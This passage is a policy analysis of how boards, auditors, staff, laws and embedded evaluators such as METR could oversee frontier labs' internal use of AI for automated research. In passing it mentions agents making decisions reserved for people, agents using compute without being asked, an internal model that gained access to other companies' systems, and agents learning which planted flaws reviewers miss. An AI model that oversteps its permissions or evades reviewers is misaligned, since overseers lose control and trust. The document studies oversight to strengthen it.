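Suppose the share was 1% in February and grew about 1.7-fold each month to its August level of 26%. Directors who met in mid-May and saw April's figure would have read that AI led about 3% of the work, and might reasonably have put off the subject until August. At that meeting they would have seen July's figure of about 15%, when the true share was already 26%. If the share had instead risen by the same number of percentage points each month, the figures at the two meetings would have been about 9% and 22%.

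Directors may not have had the figure in May, because Anthropic didn't publish the index until September. A board could address this by setting triggers for reports between meetings. For example, management might have to tell the safety committee within a week if the computing power that agents use without a person's request doubles. Management could check this usage daily instead of waiting for the next index.

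### An auditor who reports to the board

A board can also get information independently of management by setting up an internal audit function, which checks from inside the company whether its controls work and reports directly to the board. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how a frontier developer could extend this practice to catastrophic risks.

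A chief audit executive would lead the work and propose a plan of audits, typically for the next 12 months, for the board to approve. The auditors would work outside the product and safety teams, and their incentives wouldn't depend on developing or releasing models. Anyone who joined from a safety team would have to wait before auditing controls they had helped to design.

Gomez and colleagues describe three levels of audit and rate their costs relative to each other, without giving sums of money.

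| Level | What auditors test | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how the model really behaves | Fast | High | High |
| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in practice | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information | Slowly | Low | Low |

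Governance audits cost the least because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but they can give false comfort. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it had left known weaknesses unpatched. Similarly, the people who sign off on every training run at a frontier developer might no longer understand what they are signing. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining the levels of audit, though this costs the most overall.

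An audit of automation could start with a list of decisions that only people may make. The auditors would pick 30 recent decisions of these kinds, trace each one through the logs and record who proposed it, who saw the evidence and who approved it. They could do this without understanding every detail of the model.

The company would also have to choose who does the audits. An in-house team keeps sensitive information inside the company, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to secrets and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The arrangement can change, as it did at the British bank Monzo, which fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

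Audits also take up the time of the people being audited, who have to give interviews, find documents and fix the problems auditors find. Gomez and colleagues regard a yearly audit of high-risk areas as the professional norm, but warn that its findings may be out of date within months at a frontier developer. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives only limited assurance. At the growth rate in the example above, the AI-led share would more than double in that time. Continuous auditing by software would be faster, but somebody would have to oversee the software too.

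Internal audit is only as independent as the board it reports to. At Meta, a chief executive who disliked a finding could easily replace the directors who received it. This would be harder at Anthropic, where the trust elects a majority of the board. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work by Schuett on how hard it is to preserve independence in fast-moving, founder-led organisations, and the share structures suggest that the difficulty varies a lot between companies.

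### What a useful board report would contain

A board report on automation should show where people are becoming less able to see the work, and how quickly. An average such as 26% shows neither. The invented report below would fit on one page.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Question for management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | 15% | 26% | Which tasks account for the rise? |
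| Highest share in any line of research | 35%, evaluation | 80%, reward design | Could staff still do this work without agents? |
| Chip-hours agents used without a person's request | 40,000 | 300,000 | What did they investigate? |
| Reserved decisions made by an agent | 0 | 2 | Who noticed, and after how long? |
| Planted flaws that human reviewers recognised | 41% | 34% | At which step did the others get through? |
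| Longest time from a serious flag to a remedy | 3 days | 19 days | Who had the authority to act sooner? |
| Unresolved staff objections to a training run or deployment | 1 | 4 | May the committee speak to those who objected? |

The second row would probably worry a director most, although companies publish figures like the one in the first. The last row matters because disagreement is among the easiest things to lose when information is summarised for the board. A chief executive may honestly describe a divided safety team as "broadly comfortable", and directors would have no way of knowing that four people had objected in writing.

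The report should also show the date of each figure and whether a person or an agent prepared it. Each quarter, after management submits the report, internal auditors could choose two or three rows to check, which would give management a reason to take care over every row.

### Power that needs fewer people

Better information helps a board only if the board can still get its decisions carried out. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could weaken an old limit on power. Anyone trying to seize control of a country has always needed cooperation from soldiers, officials and others who could refuse. A leader whose AI systems could do these people's jobs would need far fewer of them. The risk grows if the systems obey a few leaders, if someone has secretly trained them to be loyal, or if a small group has sole access to the most capable ones.

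*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists extreme concentration of power among the problems to prepare for before AI progress becomes very fast. Stix and colleagues worry that, at an earlier stage, a company's internal use of AI could let it accumulate power undetected and eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

The argument also applies inside a company. Suppose an executive orders something improper, such as training a model to favour the executive's interests, and each person involved has a 2% chance of reporting it. If the project needs 200 people and they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is:

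1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

If agents do most of the work and the project needs only ten people, the chance falls to about 18%. Employees don't act independently, since they may share the same fears or loyalties, so 200 people are a weaker safeguard than the formula suggests. But ten people the executive chose personally would probably be weaker still.

The best reply to this argument is that automation could make an executive's misconduct easier to discover, even with fewer witnesses. Agents leave a record of their instructions and actions, and a company could search millions of these logs for improper orders. It couldn't do the same for agreements that staff make in person and never write down. Anthropic's planned searches of its development logs are meant to cover staff as well as agents.

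The logs protect nobody if the executive who gave the order can delete them or decide who reads them. It would be much more useful for internal auditors to hold a copy that no executive can alter. Even then, an engineer who refuses an order may stop a project before it starts, while an auditor reading the logs may not find out about it until the model has finished training. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, which would replace some of the resistance that engineers can offer. But people would have to check that nobody had secretly undone that training.

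Automation probably concentrates power inside these companies unless someone outside the executive team has independent access to the records. The companies still need many skilled people, so the concern is more about the trend than about present conditions.

### Staff as an informal check

Employees often learn about a problem months before any director does. They can object internally, refuse to do a task, resign or speak publicly. They can also act together, as more than 1,300 did by signing a joint statement in July 2026. A statement doesn't bind the company, but it shows leaders how many employees they might lose.

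In November 2026, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

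Six days after the Axios report, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model. Staff concern may have contributed, but the timing doesn't establish this, because Anthropic could have decided before the report appeared. The report is better evidence that employees had doubts outsiders hadn't heard about. A director who first learned of those doubts from Axios would have good reason to ask what else was missing from the board's papers.

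Staff pressure doesn't always favour caution. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their influence to reverse a decision by the board that was supposed to oversee the company. Employees may also own shares that gain value when a model is released. Those who are most worried may leave, which makes the remaining staff look more united than the whole staff was.

Employees' influence also depends on how much the company needs them. OpenAI could not have carried on as before if 700 of its 770 employees had left in 2023. A company whose agents could run training, evaluation and infrastructure with 50 people could survive a similar walkout. Anthropic's employees have some protection against losing influence this way because their special class of shares gives them a formal vote on certain matters. That vote would still count if agents did most of their work, as long as Anthropic still employed people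 willing to use it against the founders.

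## What companies must disclose and who can check it

Directors, trustees and employees can ask questions inside the company, but governments and the public depend on what it publishes or has to report. California, New York and the European Union now have rules that cover some of the models a developer uses only internally. The invented company B from earlier, where agents lead every step of reward design and a person approves each output, is a good test of these rules. Its overall figure of 26% looks unremarkable, so outsiders would probably learn about the reward work only if a rule made the company report it.

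### The laws in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework that covers internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

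New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Its duties on internal use closely resemble California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and they must register with the state. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California protects certain employees who report dangers, but the New York law does not.

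The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how developers that sign it can comply. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market, and report serious incidents throughout the model's life. For a model that a company keeps internal, the main document is a much more general safety and security framework.

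The AI Act can also cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider this exemption narrow. A model used only to help design its successor might be a borderline case. The exemption would be much harder to claim if the company also used the model to fix bugs in its products.

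Company B could meet all these duties without mentioning who leads reward design. Its framework would describe how it assesses risk, and it could truthfully report in its quarterly summary that the risk is low. Neither state law requires any disclosure specific to automated research, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) confirm in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They add that neither law would have made OpenAI disclose a 2026 incident in which one of its internal models gained access to other companies' systems.

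### How internal models escape the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. One is that both state laws refer to models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. As with Google DeepMind's rule on large-scale use, a company could decide that a trial with 50 agents doesn't count, and nobody outside would know it had made that decision.

The laws also rely on a model staying much the same between assessments. That is roughly true of a product, because customers want a stable version and the company announces the next one. But a company can retrain an internal model every week, or connect it to another system, without anything outsiders would recognise as a release. California and New York don't define which changes require a new disclosure between reports, and under the EU's Code the developer decides whether a change is "material".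 If a model improved by 1% a week, no single week's change would seem material, but after a year the model would be about 68% better.

The third gap is the hardest to close. When a company releases a model, users, researchers and journalists soon find out what it can do. Outsiders can't examine a model kept inside the company, so regulators can't work out independently which models exist or what they are doing. New York's register identifies the developers but not their internal systems, and neither state independently verifies the summaries it receives. Regulators therefore need information to know what to ask for, and often they could get it only through an investigation.

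Other industries have dealt with this by letting regulators in earlier, which shows that oversight doesn't have to wait for a product. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies submit trial protocols before testing begins. Neither comparison is perfect, since regulators can recognize a dangerous reactor reading far better than a dangerous amount of automated research.

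Whistleblowers can fill part of the gap. According to Fist and colleagues, California's protections could cover an employee who reports automated research and reasonably believes that it creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. An engineer at company B who only thought the public should know how much agents were deciding might not be protected.

### What has changed since January 2026

Several new bills and one new state law have appeared since Kwon and Casper wrote. The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors. The act would require a developer's public framework to describe how the company reviews risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model internally. It would also require the developer to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks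 from internal use, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. In November, Pistillo and colleagues still described the act as a proposal. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer to covering automated research. As Fist and colleagues describe it, a developer would have to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The word "unprompted" could exclude many cases, such as company B's, where agents speed up reward design because somebody asked them to.

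California has gone further than Congress. SB 813, signed into law on 9 September, is meant to establish independent organisations that could verify companies' safety work. On 16 November, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended in a report to the governor requiring companies to report automation levels, much as Anthropic already does voluntarily, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The legislature would still have to pass this requirement. Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a law passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028, about two months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

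| Rule or proposal | Status | What it covers on internal use | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Applies since January 2026 | Framework, quarterly risk summaries, incidents within 15 days | The public for the framework; California's Office of Emergency Services for the rest |
| RAISE Act | Due to apply from January 2027 | Framework, quarterly risk summaries, incidents within 72 hours | The public for the framework; New York's Department of Financial Services for the rest |
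| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Applies since August 2025 | Mainly a general framework, plus serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Framework, periodic risk summaries, incidents within 72 hours | The public for the framework; the US Department of Commerce for the rest |
| California's recommendation | Made in November 2026 | Automation levels | For the legislature to decide |

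None of these would require a company to publish the share of its code written by AI. A company might include the figure in a risk summary, but the summary would go to officials in confidence.

A legal requirement to publish the share would help a little. If the law set one counting rule, readers could compare the figures from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and a company couldn't raise its figure by counting different code. But Anthropic's figure would still have little room to rise, and the share wouldn't show who directed reward design at company B.

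California's recommendation would be more useful because automation levels at least describe who leads the work. But if the legislature asked only for a company-wide share, company B could comply fully by reporting 26%. The legislature would also have to decide who rates the tasks, because Anthropic's figures depend on Claude's ratings.

### Four fuller proposals

Researchers have suggested much longer lists of what companies should measure or report. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often AI systems subvert human control. Another is the capital share of research spending, which is the share spent on things like chips instead of people. A company that spent $9 billion on computing power and $1 billion on staff would have a capital share of 90%. Chan and colleagues recommend starting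 with metrics that others have neglected, which don't include the share of AI-written code.

One practical strength of the proposal is that outside researchers could do some of the work, using public sources to estimate staff numbers and the distribution of computing power. These estimates would be rough, but companies couldn't redact them.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, groups disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosure in each category. The framework could guide both public system cards and the private reports required by SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code. It would fit these rules well because they require summaries of risk but leave companies a lot of freedom over what to include.

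The minimum standard from Pistillo and colleagues is narrower, because they think agents already do most of the execution. It focuses on review and decision-making, and its measures include the share of planted flaws that people miss, the computing power agents can use at their own discretion, and any decisions reserved for people that an agent made anyway. They want CAISI, a US centre for AI standards, to set up a task force to write a first version quickly. Companies could then report directly to the government, publish the information in the reports that state laws already require, or both.

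Fist and colleagues list five categories of information:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them
- capabilities relevant to automating AI research
- each company's own automation of research
- its risk management and incidents
- the documents that specify how its models should behave.

The third category includes a measure that the other proposals mostly lack, the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones. This would show fairly directly who decides what to research. A company would need a rule for classifying experiments that an agent drafted and a researcher changed, but it needs similar rules for code.

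Fist and colleagues want Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require disclosure only for risk management, incidents and behaviour documents. They would leave the first three categories voluntary, so a company could decline to publish the ratio that would reveal most about control.

| Proposal | Who would receive the information | Would it bring out company B's reward design? |
|---|---|---|
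| Chan and colleagues | Mostly the company itself; government for some metrics, in confidence | It would give clues, such as AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* | The public and regulators | Only if the section on usage were detailed enough |
| Pistillo and colleagues | Government, the public or both, with outside checks | Yes, because companies would flag any line of research in which AI leads every task |
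| Fist and colleagues | Mostly the public | Perhaps, if the company volunteered it |

Pistillo and colleagues' standard does best on this test because they designed it partly for cases like company B's. Chan and colleagues better cover whether automation is speeding up research and whether safety research is keeping up with the rest. A regulator that could ask for only a few numbers would have to decide which problem to prioritize.

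### What to publish and what to report in confidence

The proposals differ on how much the public should see. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report four of their metrics to governments confidentially: AI's use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power and the capital share. Fist and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure and would like companies to publish how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has already published the share of its computing power that went to safety research in one week, so a broad breakdown can't be too sensitive. But if a company published how much computing power it uses for each training technique, rivals would see which techniques seem to be working.

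Separating broad results from detail therefore makes more sense than labeling whole subjects public or secret. The division below is one way to do this.

| Subject | Suitable for the public | Better reported in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Levels for each broad line of research, with the rating method | Task-by-task ratings |
| Computing power | Shares for safety research and for experiments that AI designed | Amounts for each project or technique |
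| Agents' permissions | Whether agents can start training runs without approval | The full list of permissions and systems |
| Human review | Share of planted flaws caught, and the slowest response times | The flaws themselves, and which kinds got through |
| Reserved decisions | The list, and the number of breaches | Logs and names |
| Unreleased models | Roughly how far they are ahead of public ones | Detailed test results |

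Security is the main reason for keeping the right-hand column private. A full permission list would help a thief, and an agent that had read about past planted flaws could learn which ones reviewers miss. The public could still judge fairly well from the left-hand column whether people were losing track of the work.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could publish some confidential figures as totals or averages for the whole industry. This protects companies less when few of them report. If only two developers report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. An average can also hide the company that matters most. If AI leads 10% of the research at four developers and 90% at a fifth, the average is 26%.

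Confidential reports are useful only if someone in government can understand them. Fist and colleagues recommend an annual budget of at least $84 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a direct line from the centre to a senior official. They also note that the US government tried confidential reporting in January 2024, when it used the Defense Production Act to collect information on frontier AI. The government proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

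### Secrets, rivals and the race

Companies' most obvious objection is that disclosure would give away trade secrets. This objection is much more convincing for methods than for percentages. A rival that read "AI leads 80% of our reward design" would still have to work out how to do it. The figure would help the rival somewhat, though, because knowing that something works is a good reason to invest in it.

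Fist and colleagues think these concerns are manageable. Frontier companies in the US and China probably already understand most of the general technical metrics, so publishing them would barely change who is ahead. They argue that the public interest in each company's automation outweighs its commercial sensitivity. They also point out that companies used to be more open. In 2020, OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training recipe and data. They make an exception for new breakthroughs, especially ones that companies outside the US don't know about.

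Fist and colleagues' argument is strongest for figures that companies have already chosen to publish, such as Anthropic's automation index and OpenAI's agent workdays. It is weaker for explanations of how a company achieved those figures. They may also be too optimistic about voluntary disclosure. In a competitive market, the first company to publish faces the disadvantages of disclosure alone, which is the usual reason for requiring all companies to publish at once.

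Openness about internal models could also reduce the pressure on companies to race. A developer that can't see its rivals' unreleased models has to guess how good they are and may overestimate them. If two companies are level but each believes it is three months behind, both have a reason to cut testing short. Publishing results for internal models would remove that reason.

Anthropic's safety policy supports this argument, because both of its promises to delay a dangerous model depend on its competitors' models and safeguards. Anthropic can't easily judge these while other companies keep their internal models secret. The promises rarely apply now, but more openness could make them apply more often.

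But openness could also make the race worse. A company that felt safely ahead might speed up if it learned that a rival was only two weeks behind. Governments might react similarly to news about a foreign developer. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether companies currently overestimate or underestimate each other, and outsiders have no good evidence on that. Publishing capabilities without methods at least limits the risk that a lagging company could use the information to catch up.

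### Gaming and the missing threshold

Companies will try to look good on any number the law makes them publish. A manager who wanted to report a lower automation level could ask engineers to make a small edit to each agent's plan and then record the work as a collaboration. A company could also change its definitions whenever a figure looked bad, unless it had to recalculate its old figures using the new definitions.

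Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together, since each can make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, they would be more worried if a company's use of AI in high-stakes decisions and the number of defects it found in AI's work both rose than if only one did. Reading metrics together makes them harder to game, but not impossible. In the manager's case, the automation level would fall while researchers' recorded time on experiment design stayed near zero, and an auditor who saw both figures would want to know why.

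A more basic objection is that nobody has agreed what number should trigger action. An official who learned that AI led 26% of a company's research would have no standard for calling that safe or dangerous. Fist and colleagues propose thresholds for automated research that is likely to pose severe risks. The government would encourage companies that exceed them to move staff and computing power to safety research or to new applications of AI. They don't specify the thresholds, which they want experts to set through careful analysis.

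The lack of a threshold is a good reason not to attach automatic penalties to these figures yet. But experts need comparable figures from several companies to choose a sensible threshold, so the lack of one doesn't justify keeping the figures secret. Even without a threshold, a government can spot some warning signs by comparing a company's figures with its past ones, for example if its review times suddenly lengthen.

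Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly for openness. The science of how humans might lose control of AI is still young, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Without settled standards, an auditor's verdict depends largely on judgement, so other experts need to see the evidence behind it. The most extensive outside assessment so far did not meet this demanding requirement.

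### What METR could see and publish

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the November assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

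METR used those rights to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without that notice, readers might have thought the remaining evidence was complete. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic's right to redact evidence also didn't let it veto METR's conclusions. METR had already publicly criticised the company's February risk report. Before reviewing the August report, METR saw a private version and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

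Readers still have to trust METR on a great deal because they can't see all of its evidence. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain, so a second team might have weighed it differently. Relying on one competent team would matter less if the evidence had been clear. Outside experts can disagree with METR's conclusion, but they can't show where its reasoning went wrong without seeing the evidence.

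Pistillo and colleagues report that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devoted to safety, but that this check was removed from the scope of the work midway through. They don't explain why, and the reason may have been harmless, such as a lack of time. Anthropic's published figure of about 6% for one week in July is still the company's own count.

That check would have been easier than many of the others. An assessor could have compared the total with the company's job scheduler records, then picked 100 jobs at random and checked whether each was safety research. The assessor and the company would have disagreed about some jobs, since work on making a model follow instructions can improve both safety and the product. But METR could probably have told readers how large the disputed part was without helping a rival.

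Anthropic could protect its secrets and still let more people check the evidence. It could give the complete assessment to a government body or a second evaluator bound by the same duty of confidentiality. It could also let redactions expire. Details of how it sped up its research in August 2026 would be much less useful to a competitor two years later, while outside researchers could still use them to judge whether METR was right.

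### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has since made outside access more regular. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Such embedded evaluators are outside assessors who can use a company's systems, see its data and talk to its staff much as an employee can. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

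Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. It says the aim is for evaluators to understand a developer's systems as well as the developer does.

An evaluator embedded in a company can find much that an assessor working from documents would miss, because the documents contain only what the company thought to write down. For example, an embedded evaluator could notice that nobody on the reward-design team has proposed an experiment for weeks, ask for the job records and count how many experiments the agents started. In company B's case, embedding an evaluator would probably work better than any of the laws.

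Six evaluators can't watch everything that about 30,000 agents do, because each would be responsible for 5,000. They would have to choose a few areas to examine closely and depend on AI tools for much of the rest. If those tools ran on Claude, the evaluators could miss some of the blind spots they were meant to find, because the tools could have them too.

Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Repeatability is a weakness of the current arrangement. METR's findings about Anthropic come from custom data and private conversations, so they are hard to compare with findings about OpenAI or Google DeepMind. With a common list of measures, like the one Pistillo and colleagues propose, evaluators at different companies would answer the same questions.

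Independence is harder to protect. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A non-profit that takes no payment meets the financial requirement fairly easily. A consulting firm that also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI would find it harder to show that it does. But every embedded evaluator needs the company's continued access to do its work, so it may soften a criticism without being asked.

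A legal right of access would reduce that pressure. Fist and colleagues want the federal standards centre to place its own staff inside frontier companies. If Congress also gave those staff the power to demand information, they would resemble the inspectors at nuclear plants. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act rely instead on independent verification organisations. Pistillo and colleagues cite an executive order that California's governor signed in September as a sign of official interest in embedded evaluation. That month, Anthropic and other companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with external auditors or evaluators, but a pledge lets each company choose its own evaluator and set the terms.

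Government inspectors might lack technical skill, leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they inspect, or face political pressure over what they find. It may be best to combine private evaluators who know the technology with a public body that receives their complete findings and can insist on access. Until a law provides for that, companies could at least promise to announce when they end or narrow an evaluator's access, and to explain why. Readers would then know why METR's assessment no longer included the check on safety computing power.
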